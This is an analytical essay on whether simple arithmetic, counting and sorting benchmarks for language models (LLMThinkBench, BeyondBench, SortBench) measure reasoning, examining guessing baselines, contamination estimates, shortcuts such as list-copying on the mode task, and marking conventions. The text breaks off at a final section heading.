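# Whether simple arithmetic and sorting tests measure reasoning in language models

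## What the tests contain and what a score is taken to show

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue it. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for marking the replies. Some benchmarks use questions that a child could answer with pencil and paper, asking for a sum, a count, a comparison, a sorted list, a mean, a median or the most frequent number in a list. These are elementary-operation tests, and each question, together with its stored correct answer, is an item. The makers of these tests usually report the scores as evidence about reasoning. Whether the scores are such evidence depends on how the model produces its reply and how the reply is marked.

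Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, print two replies to an item that asks for the sum of 45, 78, 23, 91, 67, 34, 89 and 12. Their standard prompt for sums tells the model to add the numbers and end with the answer in a box, written `\boxed{answer}`. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, wrote out seven additions, from 45 + 78 = 123 to 427 + 12 = 439, and put 439 in the box. A program then reads the number in the box, a step known as answer extraction, and compares it with the total that ordinary code computed when it made the item. The program marks the answer correct because the two match.

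Phi-4-reasoning also boxed 439 and got the mark. It is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps) before the answer. Its reply ran to 4,837 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, often groups of letters or digits), against 272 for Phi-4. It checked each addition by splitting the numbers into tens and units, repeated all the additions, then regrouped the list and added it up a third time. The marking program gives this reply the same credit as Phi-4's seven lines, and would give the same to a bare "439" or a lucky guess.

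### The test suites

The item illustrates LLMThinkBench, a suite of 14 tasks: sorting, comparison, sum, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute difference, maximum, minimum, mean, median, mode, and counts of the odd and even numbers in a list. A program generates new lists at random from set ranges, most of them 8 to 64 integers long. Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models. They gave each open model 42,000 items and the closed models fewer, because the makers of closed models charge for access. Average accuracy in the main table ranges from 16% for the smallest Llama model to 90% for GPT-4.1-mini.

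Their main interest was in wasted effort, and they combine accuracy with brevity in what they call the Overthinking Score:

O = 2AE / (A + E)

Here A is accuracy and E is token efficiency, which is 1 for the model with the shortest average reply and 0 for the one with the longest. O is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. For example, 90% accuracy with 10% efficiency gives 0.18. Phi-4 scores 0.863 and Phi-4-reasoning 0.352, although their accuracies are close (79% and 72%).

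*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) widened the design to 44 tasks and 101 models. The Easy Suite holds 29 of the tasks: eight in arithmetic, eight in counting, five on extreme values, three in statistics, one comparison and four others. Only this suite tests elementary operations. In the Medium Suite, models continue number sequences, and in the Hard Suite they solve puzzles such as Sudoku. GPT-5, when allowed to use tools such as code execution, scored 97% on the Easy Suite and 72% on the Hard Suite.

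LLMThinkBench and the Easy Suite probably share a good part of their data, so agreement between them does not amount to replication. For Phi-4, both papers report 78.92% accuracy, 97.46% correctly formatted answers and an average reply length of 378.6 tokens, although one averages over 14 tasks and the other over 29. Their formatting rates and reply lengths also match for many other open models. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree to the last decimal.

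*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a suite from a different group, tests only sorting. It gave seven models 1,440 lists to sort, with lengths that double from 2 items up to 256. Three basic tasks use integers, decimals and English words. Nine advanced tasks use material that is rarer in ordinary text or likely to mislead: very large or closely packed numbers, negative numbers, random letters, words with the same three letters added to the front, and number words like "one" and "three", which the model has to put in alphabetical order. Six debug tasks use the basic lists, either already sorted or with every item doubled. A model only has to copy a list that is already sorted, so if it drops items there, its failures on unsorted lists may be copying errors and be weak evidence about its ability to sort.

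The builders chose such simple material for practical reasons. One was to avoid contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A fixed set of questions tends to end up on the web and then in the next model's training data, so a generator writes new items for each evaluation. In the BeyondBench paper, Srivastava and colleagues count more than 10^15 possible items per task and estimate that a new item has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching one in a training corpus of up to 10^12 entries. Marking is also easy, since each task is a mathematical function and ordinary code can compute the answer without a human judge. And the builders can adjust the difficulty by changing the length of the list. BeyondBench does this separately for each model. If the expected reply would take up more than 85% of the model's output limit, the program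 cuts the problem size by a fifth and tries again.

### What the scores are supposed to mean

Generating test items at random makes it very unlikely that a model has seen them before. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) asked 72 small models to sort lists of 8, 16 and 32 random integers as a test of "logical reasoning". They write that because the numbers are random, performance "reflects a model's reasoning ability rather than memorization". This assumes that a model can get an item right only by recalling it or reasoning it out, but the model might also have learned a rule of thumb that happens to work on items of this sort.

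Other claims are more guarded, at least in places. Herbold says sorting shows how faithful a model is to its input, how well it compares values, and whether it can separate a word's form from its meaning. In the BeyondBench paper, Srivastava and colleagues conclude that "innate reasoning" is a bottleneck for language models, but earlier they describe the execution of known procedures as "a prerequisite for genuine reasoning", which is a much weaker claim. The LLMThinkBench paper has "basic math reasoning" in its title, but Srivastava and colleagues leave open how far models compute and how far they match patterns, and they list this question among the paper's limitations.

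Researchers also infer capabilities directly from scores on tests other than arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in AI research, where a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that people understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, and so they expect related abilities to come with it. That expectation is often sound for a person. Someone who can sort 64 numbers without a mistake can probably also follow a recipe and notice when a bill is wrong. But the expectation has to be checked before it is applied to a language model.

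Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and describes it as essential for abstract abilities like reasoning. The paper also distinguishes face validity from content validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the thing in question, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that thing. A set of sums more or less has both as a test of addition, but as a test of reasoning it has some face validity and little content validity.

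The main threat to construct validity in these tests is the shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test's items without the operation the test is meant to require. Some shortcuts don't depend on how carefully the builders wrote the test. For example, a model may have stored the answers to a published set of questions, and fresh items remove that shortcut. Other shortcuts come from the specification, which is everything that fixes what counts as a right answer, namely the wording, the item ranges and the marking rules. A specification shortcut is one made possible by a gap in the wording, the generator or the marking. Fresh items don't remove it, because a generator with a gap produces new items with the same gap.

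### Three senses of reasoning

Part of the disagreement about such tests is verbal. People who call a sorting task a reasoning task may mean any of three things.

People who say these tests measure reasoning may mean the ability to carry out a procedure correctly. Summing 64 integers takes 63 additions, and the model has to keep its place, copy each number accurately and keep track of the running total. Tests of elementary operations are well suited to measuring this ability, provided the model is actually carrying out the procedure.

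Or they may mean choosing the right procedure. This choice is most of the difficulty in a word problem, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest, based on the BeyondBench results with tools, that picking a suitable method "may be more important than extended reasoning". Elementary-operation items leave little to choose, because the prompt names the operation and sometimes includes the method. For example, LLMThinkBench's prompt for the mean includes its definition as the sum divided by the count, and its prompt for the median includes instructions for lists with an even number of elements.

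The most demanding sense of reasoning is applying a rule to unfamiliar cases. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses a similar sense, treating abstraction that is sensitive to meaning as a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. Its tasks use constructed languages, and they proved hard for models that had done well on established benchmarks. The paper considers the possibility that its tasks and the benchmarks measure different things, but finds it more plausible that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. The gap in performance alone cannot settle this, since the new tasks could just as easily be at fault, but it does show that success on familiar items need not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A random list of eight integers between −1,000 and 1,000 is a new case but not an unfamiliar one, because it looks much like any other such list.

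### From a score to reasoning

In the tradition of the psychologists Messick and Kane, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to what people conclude from it. (The *Nomological Networks* paper describes this account but prefers an older one based on how a measure correlates with others.) On Messick and Kane's view, it is useful to write out the conclusion as a series of inferences and ask what supports each one. For elementary-operation tests, the inferences run from the score to the operation, from the operation to a general procedure, and from the procedure to reasoning.

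A high score on sums is taken to show that a model has been adding, and a high score on modes that it has been counting how often each value occurs. This inference fails wherever a shortcut also produces the right answer, as in the mode task in LLMThinkBench. The generator draws values from a wide range, so a short list seldom contains the same number twice. If no number repeats, every number is a mode, and the prompt includes an instruction to return all modes. A model can then give the stored answer by copying out the list, without counting anything.

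Even if the model did perform the operation, it may not have a general procedure, one that would work on any input of the same kind and not only on the few the test sampled. Its method may work within a certain range and fail beyond it. One task in the Hard Suite is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One short recursive rule solves it for any number of disks. Srivastava and colleagues report that most open models do well with three to five disks and fail completely with six or more. Slips alone would cause some decline, because the shortest solution has 31 moves for five disks and 63 for six. But if a model is equally likely to slip on every move and solves the five-disk puzzle 80% of the time, it should solve the six-disk one a little under two thirds of the time. A fall to zero suggests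 that the model did not have the general rule, or could not keep to it over that many moves.

Carrying out a procedure perfectly does not necessarily show reasoning. The answer key for the sorting items in the LLMThinkBench and small-model studies comes from merge sort, a few lines of code that split a list in half, sort each half and merge the results. Merge sort would score 100% at every list length, but most people would consider a definition of reasoning that includes it too weak. A language model seems to do more than merge sort, because it starts from an English sentence and isn't given the code. But then the reasoning lies in getting from the sentence to the method, and an item that names the operation tests very little of that.

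Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones, because a wrong answer does not necessarily show that the model lacks the ability. The model may have chosen the right procedure but made a mistake in carrying it out, which is called an execution error. In a problem with seven additions, the model has seven chances to make such a mistake. If marking is all-or-nothing, a model that gets six additions right scores zero, the same as a model that cannot add.

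A low score may also result from the marking. In their small-model study, Srivastava and colleagues compared ways of marking 100 school science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. Human markers gave the model 93, and a program that looked for answers in a set pattern gave it 3. A similar problem may explain why Gemini-2.5-flash scores 55% in the main table of the LLMThinkBench paper but 92% in a later table with its extended thinking switched off. It formatted 63% of its answers correctly in the main table and 95% in the later one, which suggests that formatting explains the gap more than arithmetic does. But its replies in the low-scoring run were also half as long, so the model may have been cutting its work short.

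Some replies are wrong in one sense of reasoning and right in another. When given number words to sort alphabetically, OpenAI's o3-mini often converted them to integers and sorted those. Herbold took off marks because the output no longer contained the same items as the input. The model had used the wrong procedure but carried it out well. Models without the extra training in reasoning did not make this mistake.

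## How test items are generated and what can be scored without doing the task

A correct answer is evidence that a model did the operation only if the model was unlikely to reach that answer another way. The simplest alternative is to guess, and the odds of guessing correctly depend on how the generator draws its items. Srivastava and colleagues describe the LLMThinkBench generator in enough detail to calculate those odds.

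### How LLMThinkBench draws its items

For an open model, the program generates three batches of 1,000 items for each task. Each batch has its own seed, a number that determines a random number generator's output, so anyone who runs the program with the same seed gets the same items.

For tasks that use a list, the program picks a length of 8, 16, 32 or 64 with equal probability, then draws each number independently and uniformly from the 2,001 integers between −1,000 and 1,000. Multiplication uses only 2, 4 or 8 numbers because longer products would get too large. Subtraction, division, absolute difference and comparison take two integers from the same range, and the program redraws any divisor that is zero. Finally, the program checks for invalid items and replaces them.

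In the comparison task, two integers drawn this way would be equal only about once in 2,001 tries, so a model that always answered "greater than" would be right almost half the time. The program therefore picks the relation first, at random, with a probability of 0.33 for "equal", 0.33 for "less than" and 0.34 for "greater than", and then generates a pair that fits it.

### What fixed answers score

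A constant-answer baseline is the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every item without reading the numbers. On the comparison task, a model that always answers "greater than" would score 34%.

The baseline for counting even numbers takes a little more work. The range holds 1,001 even integers and 1,000 odd ones, so each number in a list is even with a probability of almost exactly one half. The chance that a list of n numbers contains k even ones is then

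P(k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. This is largest when k is half of n, so the best guess is half the length of the list. With 8 numbers, that guess is right in 70 cases out of 256, or 27%. It is right 20% of the time with 16 numbers, 14% with 32 and 10% with 64, and the average over the four lengths is about 18%. The same goes for counting odd numbers. The guess does require knowing how long the list is, though nothing about what is in it. A model that ignored even the length and always answered "4" would score about 7.5%.

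Suppose a model gives these answers on comparison and the two counting tasks and gets everything else wrong. Its average over all 14 tasks is (34 + 18 + 18) / 14, or about 5%.

That floor is too low to make a practical difference for a model that scores 90%, but it matters more for the weakest models. The smallest Llama model averages 16.3%, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scores 12.8% after Srivastava and colleagues compress its weights to four bits each. If these models were guessing on the three tasks, the guesses would account for about 30% of the Llama model's score and almost 40% of the compressed Qwen model's. Without compression, the same Qwen model scores 21.3%, five points above the Llama model, but guessing habits alone could produce a gap of that size between two weak models.

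### Correcting for guesses

Examiners have a standard correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests, and it can be used here too:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The correction for guessing assumes that the model can really do a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. If a guess succeeds at rate g, the observed score is p = k + (1 − k)g. For example, a score of 67% on comparison, where g is 1/3, corrects to 50%.

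The correction is sound only if guesses succeed as often on the items the model cannot do as on the test as a whole. That is roughly true of comparison but not of counting, where the model is likely to fail on the long lists, which are also the hardest to guess. A model that counts correctly in lists of 8 and answers half the length for all the others would score 36%. With g at 18%, the formula gives its real ability as 22%, but it can do a quarter of the items. Correcting separately at each length removes the error.

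The formula also assumes that a model guesses whenever it fails to count. If a model instead tries to count and makes a mistake, the correction lowers its score for guesses it never made. The replies can help distinguish the two cases. A model that guesses half the length will answer 32 for most lists of 64 numbers, whatever they contain, while a model that miscounts will give answers close to the true count of each list.

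The correction also doesn't account for rules that use only a small part of the input. On comparison, a model that answers "equal" when the two numbers look identical and "greater than" otherwise scores 67%. If the program spreads the unequal pairs evenly over the range, about half of them have opposite signs, and the signs alone show which number is greater. A model that checks for identical numbers, then looks at the signs, and guesses only when the signs match would score about 83% without ever comparing the sizes of two numbers.

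Forcing a third of the pairs to be equal raises this shortcut's score. Without that step, using the signs and guessing would score about 75%. The balancing lowered the best score possible by always giving the same answer from 50% to 34%, but it also added many items that can be answered without any sense of order.

### Whether a model could have seen the items

A model might also be right because it remembers the answer. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the chance of this happening with a new item is less than one in a thousand. Their formal argument treats the generator as a function of its settings (such as the length of the list) and a random seed. They put the number of combinations of settings and seed above 10^15, and infer that two different combinations give the same question with a probability of at most 10^−15. They then multiply that probability by the 10^12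 entries of a very large corpus to get one in a thousand.

The count does not support the inference, because different seeds can produce the same question, and must when there are more seeds than possible questions. The paper's abstract describes the 10^15 as unique instances, but the formal argument counts combinations. The difference doesn't matter for lists, because even eight numbers make about 2.6 × 10^26 different lists when drawn from −1,000 to 1,000, the range Srivastava and colleagues give as their example for arithmetic.

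The difference is large for tasks on two integers. All four such tasks in LLMThinkBench draw their numbers from the range −1,000 to 1,000, which allows 2,001 × 2,001 questions, or about 4 million. Two random subtraction items would match about once in 4 million tries, far more often than once in 10^15. A two-integer task would have to draw each number from a range of about 32 million values to have 10^15 distinct questions, so the figure cannot be a count of questions for any of these four tasks.

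Four million questions is a small amount of training data, since every subtraction in the range, with its answer, would fit in a text file of less than 100 megabytes. Random generation alone therefore cannot exclude recall on these tasks, though this doesn't show that any model has memorised the answers, and learning to subtract may well be easier than storing 4 million separate facts. LLMThinkBench probably also repeats some questions. Only 2,001 comparison questions have two equal numbers, and three batches need about 990 of them. If the program picks them with equal probability, about a fifth of the 990 will repeat an earlier item.

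The guarantee also applies to each item separately. If each of 1,000 items has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a match, about one match could be expected. Remembering a single item would change a task's score by only a tenth of a point, so "provably negligible" is a better description of the effect on the score than of the chance of any overlap.

A more practical weakness is that Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 for every BeyondBench experiment, so that others could reproduce the results. Because the code is public, anyone can regenerate the same items, which are in effect a fixed test set. LLMThinkBench's public leaderboard also links each result to the model's raw outputs, which often repeat the numbers in the question. Items that were new when generated can reach the web this way, like those of any other benchmark. Evaluators could avoid this problem by choosing a new seed for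 each evaluation and publishing it afterwards.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only exact copies. If a model learns a general strategy from similar problems, they count that as genuine learning, which BeyondBench is meant to measure. This is reasonable if what the model learns is general, but practice on similar problems can also teach it regularities that hold only for one generator's items.

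### Cues in random problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening with simple logic problems. The experiment used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that is far smaller than current models. BERT only labelled each problem true or false, without writing out any steps.

Each problem lists some facts about a person called Alice, some rules (such as "If smart and cautious, sad") and a query, such as whether Alice is sad. The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, with up to four times as many rules, and takes at most six steps of deduction. To check that BERT was large enough to solve these problems, Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that most of its layers each carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem of up to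 ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote two generators. Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements are true. Label-Priority first labels statements true or false at random, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either can produce any allowed problem. They sampled 560,000 problems from each generator, trained one copy of BERT on each set, and tested both copies on new problems from both generators.

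| Generator used in training | Generator used in testing | No deduction needed | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Each copy did very well on new problems from the generator it had trained on, but much worse on harder problems from the other. Training on both generators did not solve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. The rules of logic are the same in every version, so a model that had learned to apply them would not have failed this way.

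BERT had instead learned cues, including the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so queries in problems with many rules tend to be true. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for half the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. To check that BERT was using this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original Rule-Priority model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced set. A model trained on balanced data scored higher on Label-Priority problems, at 68.1% against 57.3%.

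Removing one cue therefore helps, but removing all of them is impractical. If a cue makes the answer "true" with probability p, where p is more than a half, then balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of the problems that have it. To end up with as many problems as before, the builder has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are "true", and the factor is about 5.5. If the average length of the rules also falls within a certain narrow band, 97.5% are "true" and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6. Cues predict the answer better in combination, so the cost rises steeply with each one. Zhang and colleagues also argue that some cues may be too complicated for a person to think of, in which case nobody can balance them away.

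The link between the number of rules and the answer comes from logic itself, not from careless mistakes in the generators. Zhang and colleagues found it in both generators and under uniform sampling. A correctly programmed test of counting even numbers has a similar cue, because the count in a random list tends to be close to half the list's length.

How far the result applies to current models is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT for the task on the output of one or two generators, while a general-purpose model is trained on arithmetic from many sources, so it is less likely to learn patterns peculiar to any one of them. That becomes more likely if developers train on the output of a public generator. A high score on new items from that generator would then be weak evidence that the model had learned the operation.

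### Which tasks are well protected

Such cues help much less when a task has many possible answers. The logic problems had only two, so following a cue that was right 90% of the time gave a score of 90%. The sum of eight integers can be anywhere from −8,000 to 8,000, and a cue that only gives it to the nearest hundred scores nothing. The BeyondBench paper notes that NPHardEval, an earlier benchmark that also generates its items, consists mainly of yes/no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

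The reply works for some tasks and not for others. The table below gives the best simple guess for each LLMThinkBench task, the score it should get, and the number of distinct questions the generator can produce. It omits the mode task because copying out the whole list is often correct. All the figures follow from the published ranges.

| Task | Guess | Expected score | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
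| Comparison | "greater than" | 34% | 4 million |
| Even count, odd count | half the list length | 18% | over 10^26 |
| Maximum, minimum | the first number in the list | 6% | over 10^26 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.2% | 4 million for two numbers, over 10^26 for eight |
| Median | 0 | 0.1% | over 10^26 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 0.1% | 4 million |
| Subtraction, division | 0 | 0.05% | 4 million |
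| Sum, mean | 0 | 0.02% | over 10^26 |
| Sorting | the list as it stands | under 0.001% | over 10^26 |

A model is unlikely to do well on sums, means, medians or sorting by guessing or recalling answers. If it regularly gets the sum of 64 random integers right, it has almost certainly combined all 64, although the score doesn't show how. Subtraction, division and absolute difference are also hard to guess, but they have few enough possible questions that a model could recall the answers. Comparison is vulnerable to both guessing and recall. An average over all 14 tasks hides these differences, so separate scores for each task would be much more informative.

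Models can't answer the counting tasks from memory, but the answers are fairly easy to guess, and exact marking is the main thing that stops guesses from scoring well. For a list of 64 numbers, a guess of 32 is within four of the true count about three quarters of the time, so partial credit would heavily reward guessing. Counting has about twice as much weight in BeyondBench's Easy Suite as in LLMThinkBench.

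A test builder could lower the baseline by choosing the answer first, as the comparison task already does. If the program picked the number of even values with equal probability from zero to the length of the list, then filled the list to match, the best fixed guess for each length would score about 5% on average instead of 18%. The new lists would also contain cues, because the first few numbers would now help predict the rest. It would therefore be better to run both versions and compare the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two generators. A model that counts should do about equally well on both, while one that always guesses half the length would fall from 18% to about 5%.

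## How the question is worded and where it has more than one right answer

A question has a specification shortcut when a reply that needs no calculation matches the answer key. A model can also do the operation correctly but get no credit because it follows a different convention from the key. The mode task in LLMThinkBench can have both problems, often on the same list.

### The mode when no number repeats

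*LLMThinkBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines the mode as the set of all values that occur most often in a list. Its prompt includes an instruction to return every such value, separated by commas.

Each number in the list 412, −87, 903, −551, 26, 778, −340, 159 appears once. If every value tied for most frequent counts as a mode, all eight numbers are modes and the correct reply is the whole list. But many people learned at school that such a list has no mode.

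Most of the test's lists are like this, because the range holds 2,001 integers and the published description of the generator includes no step that forces a repeat. The chance that n numbers are all different is

P(n) = 2001/2001 × 2000/2001 × … × (2001 − n + 1)/2001

The table shows how often each kind of list should occur.

| List length | No number repeats | Exactly one mode | A tie between some of the numbers |
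|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 77.9% | 19.7% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 25.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 16.4% | 6.9% |

These figures would be wrong if the program's validity check rejected lists without repeats. That seems unlikely, since Srivastava and colleagues treat such lists as legitimate and give the answer for them, but the published description doesn't state what the check rejects.

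Copying out the list is therefore right about 77% of the time. The next table shows how this and three other replies that need no counting score under three possible marking rules.

| Reply to every item | All modes required | Any one mode accepted | "No mode" required when nothing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| The first number | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| "No mode" | 0% | 0% | 77% |
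| An empty set | 0% | 0% | 77%, if it counts as "no mode" |

LLMThinkBench's definition and prompt require all the modes, although its parsing rules also mention a check that would accept any one of them. Choosing a different rule would not solve the problem. Because the lists are short and drawn from a wide range, some reply that needs no counting scores at least 77% under each rule.

A model that counts perfectly but answers "no mode" when nothing repeats would score only 23% under LLMThinkBench's definition, less than a third of what it would score by copying the list. Copying also keeps the reply short, so it raises the Overthinking Score through brevity as well as accuracy.

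### What this does to the published scores

Copying the numbers on the mode task adds 5.5 points to an average over 14 tasks. Together with guessing on comparison and counting, this brings the floor to about 10.5%, almost two thirds of the smallest Llama model's average. It is unclear whether that model answers this way, since a small model may not be able to copy 64 numbers without a mistake.

The convention can lower a strong model's score as much as it can raise a weak one's. A model that answered "no mode" whenever nothing repeated, but was perfect on the other 13 tasks, would average 94.5%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both reach 97% in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of reasoning. If those averages cover the same 14 tasks, both models must usually have given numbers where nothing repeated. For models below 94.5%, such as GPT-4.1-mini at 90%, the average alone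 can't rule out a habit of answering "no mode".

The convention also matters for how Srivastava and colleagues explain their results. Across all models, accuracy averaged 65% on the three statistical tasks (mean, median and mode) and 81% on finding the largest or smallest number. The researchers suggest that models struggle with multi-step procedures, even when each step is easy. But if the models had counted correctly and answered "no mode" where nothing repeated, they would have scored 23% on the mode. An overall 65% would then mean about 85% on the mean and median, which is better than on the largest and smallest numbers. Some models may also have gained from copying, in which case the 65% overstates their ability. A separate score for the mode would help to distinguish these explanations.

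Scores by list length would also help. The model that answers "no mode" scores 1% on lists of 8 and 64% on lists of 64, so it would seem to improve as the lists get longer. A model that copies the list falls from 99% to 36%, just as a model might if it counted well in short lists but made mistakes in long ones. An evaluator could tell these two apart by scoring the lists of 64 that have a repeat separately from those that don't. The model that copies gets every list without a repeat right and every other list wrong. A model that counts should do well on both, though it has more to write when nothing repeats.

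### The range of the numbers matters

Users of LLMThinkBench can set their own number range and list lengths, which changes how often copying the list gives the right answer. The *LLMThinkBench* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the default as lists of 8 numbers between −100 and 100. Copying is right 87% of the time with those settings, but only 37% of the time with the same range and all four list lengths, because most long lists contain a repeat when there are only 201 possible values. Two people could therefore test the same model with the same software and get very different mode scores, even though the model's ability to count is the same.

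A better generator would give each list a single most frequent value by repeating one number. All three marking rules would then give the same answer, and copying the list or answering "no mode" would score nothing. If one value appears twice and the rest once, giving the first number would still be correct for 25% of lists of 8 and 3% of lists of 64. The builder could also add some lists with ties to check whether models return all the modes, and report those results separately.

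### One valid answer or a set of them

Srivastava and colleagues designed BeyondBench partly to handle questions with several right answers. They criticise earlier benchmarks that generate their items, such as DyVal, for not guaranteeing that each problem has either one solution or a complete list of solutions. Without that guarantee, a benchmark can mark a valid answer wrong because it differs from the stored one. BeyondBench's programs compute every valid solution and accept any of them.

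Srivastava and colleagues give two examples of tasks with several solutions, N-Queens and finding the mode. In N-Queens, the player places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. Here it is clear what counts as a correct answer, because each solution is a complete board and any valid board is accepted.

For the mode, it is less clear what counts as a solution. The list 5, 5, 8, 8, 2 has two modes, 5 and 8. The reply "5" is correct if each mode is a solution, but incomplete if the only solution is the set containing both. The effect of accepting any valid solution therefore depends on which reading is used. BeyondBench describes matching replies "against each of them", which fits the first reading better.

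The choice matters because BeyondBench's example settings also use values from −1,000 to 1,000, with lists of 8 to 64 numbers. If each length is equally likely, about 71% of lists have no repeats. A model could score about 71% by copying the list if the marking requires every mode, or slightly more by giving the first number if any one mode is enough. The effect on the overall score is smaller than in LLMThinkBench because the mode is one of 29 tasks in the Easy Suite, so 71% on it adds about 2.4 points to the average.

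A model's mode scores on the two benchmarks may therefore not be comparable. A model that has learned to return the whole list could do very well on LLMThinkBench and fail on BeyondBench, even if it counts equally well on both.

### Correct calculations that don't match the key

The LLMThinkBench paper includes proofs that sorting, addition, division and most of the other operations have exactly one correct result. Srivastava and colleagues say this eliminates ambiguity in the evaluation. But the proofs only cover the mathematical functions. A model also has to work out which function an English sentence describes and then write the result as an answer, and either step can be ambiguous.

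The proof shows, for example, that dividing an integer by a nonzero integer gives a unique fraction, but the prompt calls for a floating-point number (a decimal) without specifying how many decimal places. Only about 5% of the quotients in the test have an exact decimal form. The others go on forever, like 1/3 = 0.333…, so the model has to cut them off at some point.

Srivastava and colleagues round the stored answer to six places and accept replies within a tolerance, but their parsing rules give the tolerance only as ε, without a value. Its size can change scores greatly. A model that always divides correctly but rounds to two places would score 100% with a tolerance of 0.01, but only about 3% with an exact match to six places, since few of the quotients fit into two places. The looser tolerance would give little extra credit for guessing. Always answering 0 would be right 0.5% of the time,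 up from 0.05% with exact marking.

The prompt for the mean is clearer because the model is told to give the exact value. Every list length is a power of two, so the exact mean always has a finite decimal form, with at most three decimal places for 8 numbers and six for 64. In one of the paper's examples, eight numbers add up to −3,630, so the mean is −453.75. If the sum had been −3,629, the mean would have been −453.625, and a model that rounded to two places would have been wrong under exact marking.

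Rounding in this case is a failure to follow the instruction, not an error in addition or division. The table shows what a model would score under exact marking if it calculated perfectly but had one habit that didn't match the answer key.

| Habit | 8 numbers | 16 | 32 | 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "no mode" when nothing repeats | 1% | 6% | 22% | 64% | 23% |
| Rounds the mean to two decimal places | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 23% |
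| Drops repeated numbers when sorting | 99% | 94% | 78% | 36% | 77% |
| Counts a repeated even number only once | 99% | 97% | 88% | 61% | 86% |

Three of the four scores fall as the lists get longer, even though the model's ability to calculate doesn't change. An evaluator who saw only the scores might easily conclude that the model loses track in long lists.

Leaving repeated numbers out of a sorted list or a count contradicts the definitions that Srivastava and colleagues give, which require both to include every occurrence. The wording also supports keeping repeats, since most people asked to sort a list would keep them. SortBench can detect when a model drops repeats while sorting, because some of its debug lists contain every item twice.

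The correct order also depends on whether the items are sorted as numbers or as text. As numbers, 26 comes before 1,000, but as text, "1000" comes before "26" because the character 1 comes before 2. LLMThinkBench's prompt refers to a "list of numbers" in "ascending order", which leaves little doubt that numerical order is intended. Even when the wording is clear, a model can confuse the two orders, as o3-mini did with SortBench's number words.

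### Mistakes with a regular pattern

Some misreadings can be detected from the wrong answers. LLMThinkBench's subtraction prompt has the form "Subtract 30 from 100", and the correct answer is 70. The wording is unambiguous, but the number to take away comes first, so a model that subtracts in reading order gets −70. This model would score close to zero on subtraction but perfectly on absolute difference, where the sign doesn't matter. An evaluator can find such cases by counting the wrong answers with the right size and the wrong sign.

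Positions in a list can be ambiguous in a similar way. People usually count from 1, while Python and many other programming languages count from 0. If the largest number is third in the list, its position is 3 by one convention and 2 by the other. Both conventions are reasonable in BeyondBench's "sum of max indices" task unless the prompt specifies where counting starts. If the largest number appears k times, the two sums of its positions differ by k. A model that always used a different convention from the answer key would score zero, but its answers would always be off by exactly k, unlike those of a model that couldn't find the largest number.

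Because a program marks these tests, it would be easy to compute a second answer key for each plausible convention and report how many of the answers marked wrong match it. The LLMThinkBench paper sorts errors into five kinds: incorrect arithmetic, the wrong procedure, the wrong format, incomplete work and unrelated output. None quite fits a correct calculation under another convention. A position counted from 0 would probably be classed as an arithmetic error, and "no mode" as a wrong procedure.

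In the BeyondBench paper, Srivastava and colleagues recognise the general problem, citing Opus and Lawsen's argument that ambiguous specification explains some of the failures that other researchers had blamed on poor reasoning. They address it by having programs verify each problem's answers. This guarantees that the answer key is correct for the formal problem, but not that the English prompt describes that problem and no other.

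### Whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9

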